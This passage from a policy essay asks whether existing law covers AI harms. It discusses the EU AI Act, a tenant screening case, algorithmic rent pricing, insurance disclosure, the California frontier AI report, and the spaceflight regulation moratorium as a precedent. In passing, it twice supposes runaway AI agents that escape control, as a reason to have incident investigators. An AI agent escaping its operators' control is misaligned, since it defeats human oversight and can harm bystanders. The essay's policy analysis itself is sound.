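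The European Commission's *AI Act*, by contrast, calls existing legislation "insufficient" because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment weakened that example by confirming that the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Weapons and runaway agents are better examples of where existing law falls short.

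Consumer advocates rely largely on individual cases, such as Mary Louis's claim against SafeRent, which show that harm occurs but not how often. Her case also shows that a general law can produce a remedy, though only after she had lost the flat. Tenants and job applicants often do not know that software has screened them, so they cannot complain about it under any law. This is one reason EPIC and other consumer groups opposed the moratorium.

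Academic work falls between the two camps. Babwah Brennen and colleagues compared existing protections with known risks in housing, employment, insurance, lending and the information people receive. Discrimination law covers most biased hiring and lending, whatever tool the company uses. Coverage is thinner where older laws require proof of conduct that software makes unnecessary. Antitrust law, for example, generally requires proof of an agreement between competitors, but landlords who all follow the same pricing program may never speak to each other. The Biden administration estimated that such programs cost affected renters an average of $70 a month. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes the software, while cities including San Francisco and Philadelphia passed narrow bans on pricing tools that use competitors' private data. These bans are in effect AI-specific rules, and they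 address the problem without a trial over what counts as an agreement.

The same survey found that no state required insurers to tell customers when AI had helped set a price or decide a claim, although about half required some disclosure to regulators. As a legal survey, it can show which duties are missing but not how much harm their absence allows.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics at the governor's request, drew on the history of industries such as tobacco, in which companies knew about dangers long before the public did. It recommended incident reporting and outside checks. The comparison applies directly to AI developers because they see their models' failures first, though historical comparisons can always be chosen to suit a conclusion.

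The case for relying on existing law has also weakened since ICLE filed its comments. The comments cite the 2022 circular on explaining credit refusals, which the consumer finance bureau had already withdrawn, and the bureau has since ended disparate impact claims under the credit act. The FTC has cancelled its order against Rytr. Each decision may be defensible, but the argument that general rules make AI-specific ones unnecessary depends on agencies enforcing the general rules.

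ICLE's favourite precedent is the law on commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing rules to protect passengers until the industry had gathered experience, and ICLE credits that restraint with helping private space companies grow. Congress has extended the ban several times, most recently to 2028, so waiting for evidence can take a long time. Space passengers also sign a form accepting the risk, which bystanders to an AI accident do not. During the ban, the agency still licensed every launch, protected people on the ground and investigated accidents. Following this precedent for AI would mean postponing detailed design rules but keeping some form of launch approval and an official who investigates when an agent escapes.
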